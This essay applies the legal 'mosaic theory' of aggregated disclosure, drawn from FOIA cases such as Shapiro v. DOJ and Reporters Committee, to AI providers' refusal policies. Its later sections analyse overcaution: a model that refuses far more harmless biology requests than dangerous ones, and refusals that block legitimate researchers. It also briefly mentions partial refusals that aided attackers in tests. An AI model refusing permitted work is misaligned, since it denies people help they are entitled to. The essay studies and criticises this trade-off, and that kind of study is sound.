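- If one person in 60,000 has the disease, that chance is about 1%. Finding the drug on the list raises the reader's belief to 98%.

A group of 600 hides someone with a common illness well but barely hides someone with a rare illness and visible symptoms. The Navy could protect both by deleting mentions of the rare drugs and releasing the rest.

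Sometimes segregation leaves too much in. In *Alirez v. National Labor Relations Board* (1982), which the U.S. Department of Justice describes in the same issue, a trial court had let the board withhold only the names, addresses and phone numbers in employees' statements about misconduct at work. The appeals court let the board withhold the statements in full, because they concerned so few incidents and people that anyone who knew about the incidents could easily have identified the speakers.

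### Public records collected in one file

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a man's FBI rap sheet was private, even though much of the information in it was already on record in courthouses and police stations. Journalists had asked the FBI for the rap sheet, which lists arrests, charges and convictions. The Court reasoned that searching for those records around the country takes far more effort than reading a summary in one place.

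A reader doesn't have to infer anything from a rap sheet. The work needed to collect the records protected the man, but Lermen and colleagues' tests on forum users showed that this protection weakens as software takes over the searching. Like the compilation rule for classified information, the decision restricts only the government's own collection and leaves the original records open.

The Court protected the rap sheet partly because it would have revealed information about a private citizen and very little about the government. Tatel used the same distinction to reach the opposite result for the detainees. A list of people the government has jailed shows how it uses its power, so the public has a much stronger claim to see that list.

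### Operation Mosaic and the FBI's search slips

In 1982, FBI director William Webster published an article describing a test called Operation Mosaic. He reviewed how people could combine harmless-looking FOIA releases with records released at other times, or with their own knowledge, and so expose the bureau's sources and investigations. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence. The D.C. Circuit's account of the article in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) does not give the number of records the FBI combined or how often this exposed anything, so we cannot tell from it how common the problem was.

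Ryan Shapiro, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sued the FBI over a related problem. According to *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules* (Linhorst, 2017), Shapiro had filed 58 requests for files from investigations of animal-rights extremists, and the FBI had answered 42 of them by saying it had no records. FOIA lets the bureau say this even when it has records, if admitting they exist could expose an informant or a secret investigation. Shapiro then requested the search slips, on which FBI staff list the files they find for each request.

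Linhorst describes a hypothetical case from the litigation. Someone who suspects that a Mr Jones is an FBI informant requests all records mentioning him, and the FBI replies that it has none. If the search slip lists a file, the requester knows the reply was false and can conclude that Jones is an informant. To prevent this, the FBI withheld all search slips from the previous 25 years for requests about investigative files.

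In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, Judge Moss (2016) accepted that the problem was serious but rejected the FBI's policy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2016), the FBI would have withheld hundreds of unprotected records for every one that might let a skilled requester infer something protected. Moss found that FOIA did not allow this.

The policy's one advantage was that the FBI's refusals revealed nothing, because it withheld every search slip. If it had withheld only the slips that contradicted an earlier reply, each refusal would have exposed a hidden file. A database auditor can avoid the same leak by deciding whether to answer a query without looking at the true answer.

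In 2017, Moss let the FBI withhold the slips still in dispute. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), Moss considered them "part of a complex mosaic" about current operations, on which the FBI had received a huge number of related requests. The FBI explained its reasons in a declaration only the judge could read. Withholding a group of related slips can hide which ones matter, as long as the group includes slips from searches that found nothing, and it keeps back far less than a policy covering 25 years of slips.

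Deciding case by case also let Moss reject or postpone ruling on some of the FBI's other claims. Moss found the FBI's statements about intelligence sources too broad and conclusory, and could not tell from the evidence whether disclosing certain file numbers would help anyone evade the law.

In a separate lawsuit, Shapiro sought the FBI's records on mosaic theory. A search slip listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, but the bureau later said they were irrelevant or that it had destroyed them. A search for "Operation Mosaic" produced five more results. Two concerned a human trafficking operation and a business with "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI described the other three only as counterintelligence and organised crime information, the two areas Webster had singled out.

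In 2019, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the FBI had not explained why files on the search slip were irrelevant or how it knew that others no longer existed. The judges ruled only on the quality of the explanation, so the decision doesn't show that the FBI was hiding a study.

### How to test a mosaic claim

David Pozen made the best-known criticism of these cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepted that the theory is essentially valid but argued that agencies apply it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. Agencies had begun to use it more aggressively after September 11, and Pozen wanted judges to examine their claims more closely than precedent required. Jaffer (2010) similarly writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that, although few people dispute that small facts can add up to a significant one, many dispute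 whether this entitles the government to withhold or collect information.

The argument can also work against the government. In later lawsuits over phone records, judges had to consider whether bulk collection counts as a search of each person's life, even if a single call record reveals little. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* concludes that the collection raises important privacy concerns if the government's own reasoning in FOIA cases is right. Law professor Orin Kerr, a critic of extending the argument this way, asks how a court would decide when enough pieces form a mosaic, a question that is also difficult for FOIA judges.

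The main reply to Pozen, from *Sims*, is that judges cannot see the whole picture and an agency may give the secret away by explaining it. A declaration that only the judge reads, like the one Moss accepted, partly solves this problem, but the requester cannot challenge its contents. Scalia thought such declarations distorted normal court procedure more than a judge's private reading of the records does, because the judge hears only one side's arguments.

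An agency could also test its claim by giving one group of analysts everything already public and another group the same material plus the disputed records, then comparing their conclusions. Analysts with security clearances could do this without leaking anything. If the second group did no better, the agency would lose its best argument for withholding the records. It could still object that a foreign service has better analysts or secret sources, but it would then have to tell the judge what extra knowledge it had in mind. A claim that passed the test would deserve more deference than an official's unsupported prediction.

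### A weapon article based on open sources

FOIA cases concern records that the government holds, but in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a private magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, said the article relied on unclassified sources. The government argued that the law on nuclear secrets applied even to information that someone had worked out from public material.

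Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a weapon but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress a dangerous conclusion that someone draws from public facts.

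Warren's concern about time was about marginal risk. A ban has no benefit once someone else publishes the same conclusion, as happened here.

### What an AI provider should record

An AI company that refuses to answer a question because of aggregation has much the same power as an agency with a mosaic claim, but usually no judge reviews its decision. The company could hold itself to a stricter standard by recording, for each rule that leads to such refusals, the conclusion to protect, the pieces that would reveal it, the reader the company has in mind and the marginal risk of answering. The table shows a possible record for the employee who asks their employer's assistant where the employer is looking for offices.

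| | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Sensitive business information | Which of four firms the company plans to buy |
| Pieces | Several related questions | Earlier answers about travel, translators and software, plus the office search |
| Assumed reader | A malicious user | An employee who knows the industry and can search the web |
| Marginal risk | The answer could contribute to harm | The answer would raise the reader's belief from 70% to 90% |

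A reviewer could disprove the specific version, for example by finding that property websites already advertise the company's search for offices. The assumed reader could then get that piece without the assistant, so the marginal risk may be almost nothing. Nobody can check the vague version, because it would fit any question about the company.

The employee must not see the full record, since it reveals the planned purchase. The assistant could tell the employee only that it doesn't discuss future office locations and how to appeal. On appeal, an independent reviewer with access to the secret would read the full record, much as Moss read the FBI's declaration. The assistant should give everyone the same reply to that question, whether or not the company is planning a purchase. Otherwise, employees could infer the purchase from the refusal.

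Segregability is useful here too. If the employee also asks how to book a meeting room, the assistant can answer that part. But the provider has to check what the partial answer reveals when combined with everything else, because partial refusals still helped the attacker in Liao and colleagues' tests.

Broad rules can block legitimate users. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the dangerous biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but also 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests deserve a refusal. At those rates, GPT-6 Astra would refuse about 17 more dangerous requests and about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 additional harmless refusals for each additional dangerous request refused.

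Moss objected to this kind of ratio in the FBI's policy. It may still be worth accepting if one dangerous answer could do enormous damage. The real ratio could also be lower, because test questions are probably more borderline than everyday ones. But a company can't judge the trade-off from its refusal rate across all traffic, since most users never ask about biology. It needs separate figures for the researchers who do, including how many refusals it reverses on appeal and how long each appeal takes.

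### Wider access for vetted users

Some of these refusals are unavoidable as long as the provider treats all users alike. Glukhov and colleagues proved that limiting leakage also limits usefulness, but their proof applies to a filter that cannot distinguish the purchasing manager from the curious employee. If the company knows who is asking, it can answer the manager and refuse the employee.

An AI provider can choose which users get more information. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would give some vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of GPT-5. An agency has less freedom under FOIA, because a requester can publish whatever the agency releases.

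The record of each refusal can help a provider decide how much more to show a vetted user. A rule that assumes the reader is an anonymous beginner may make little sense for a vaccine researcher whose employer has confirmed the project. The provider could lift that rule for questions in the researcher's field and keep the other restrictions. Vetting is a much weaker reason to lift a rule if the conclusion it protects would be dangerous no matter who had it, or if the researcher could easily pass it on.

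Vetting also wrongly refuses some legitimate users. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist at a little-known institution may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than someone at a famous university. A provider that accepts only well-known employers would turn away many of the people the programme was meant to help. It could also accept other evidence, such as a supervisor's confirmation or a record of published work, and let applicants appeal.

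The number of people given access also matters. The Anthropic platforms that ran without biological-weapons filters had about 50,000 vetted users. If one vetted person in 10,000 intended harm, a group that size would include about five such people, while a group of 500 would have a 95% chance of including none. Staff could also investigate every alert from the smaller group, as a company's security team can.
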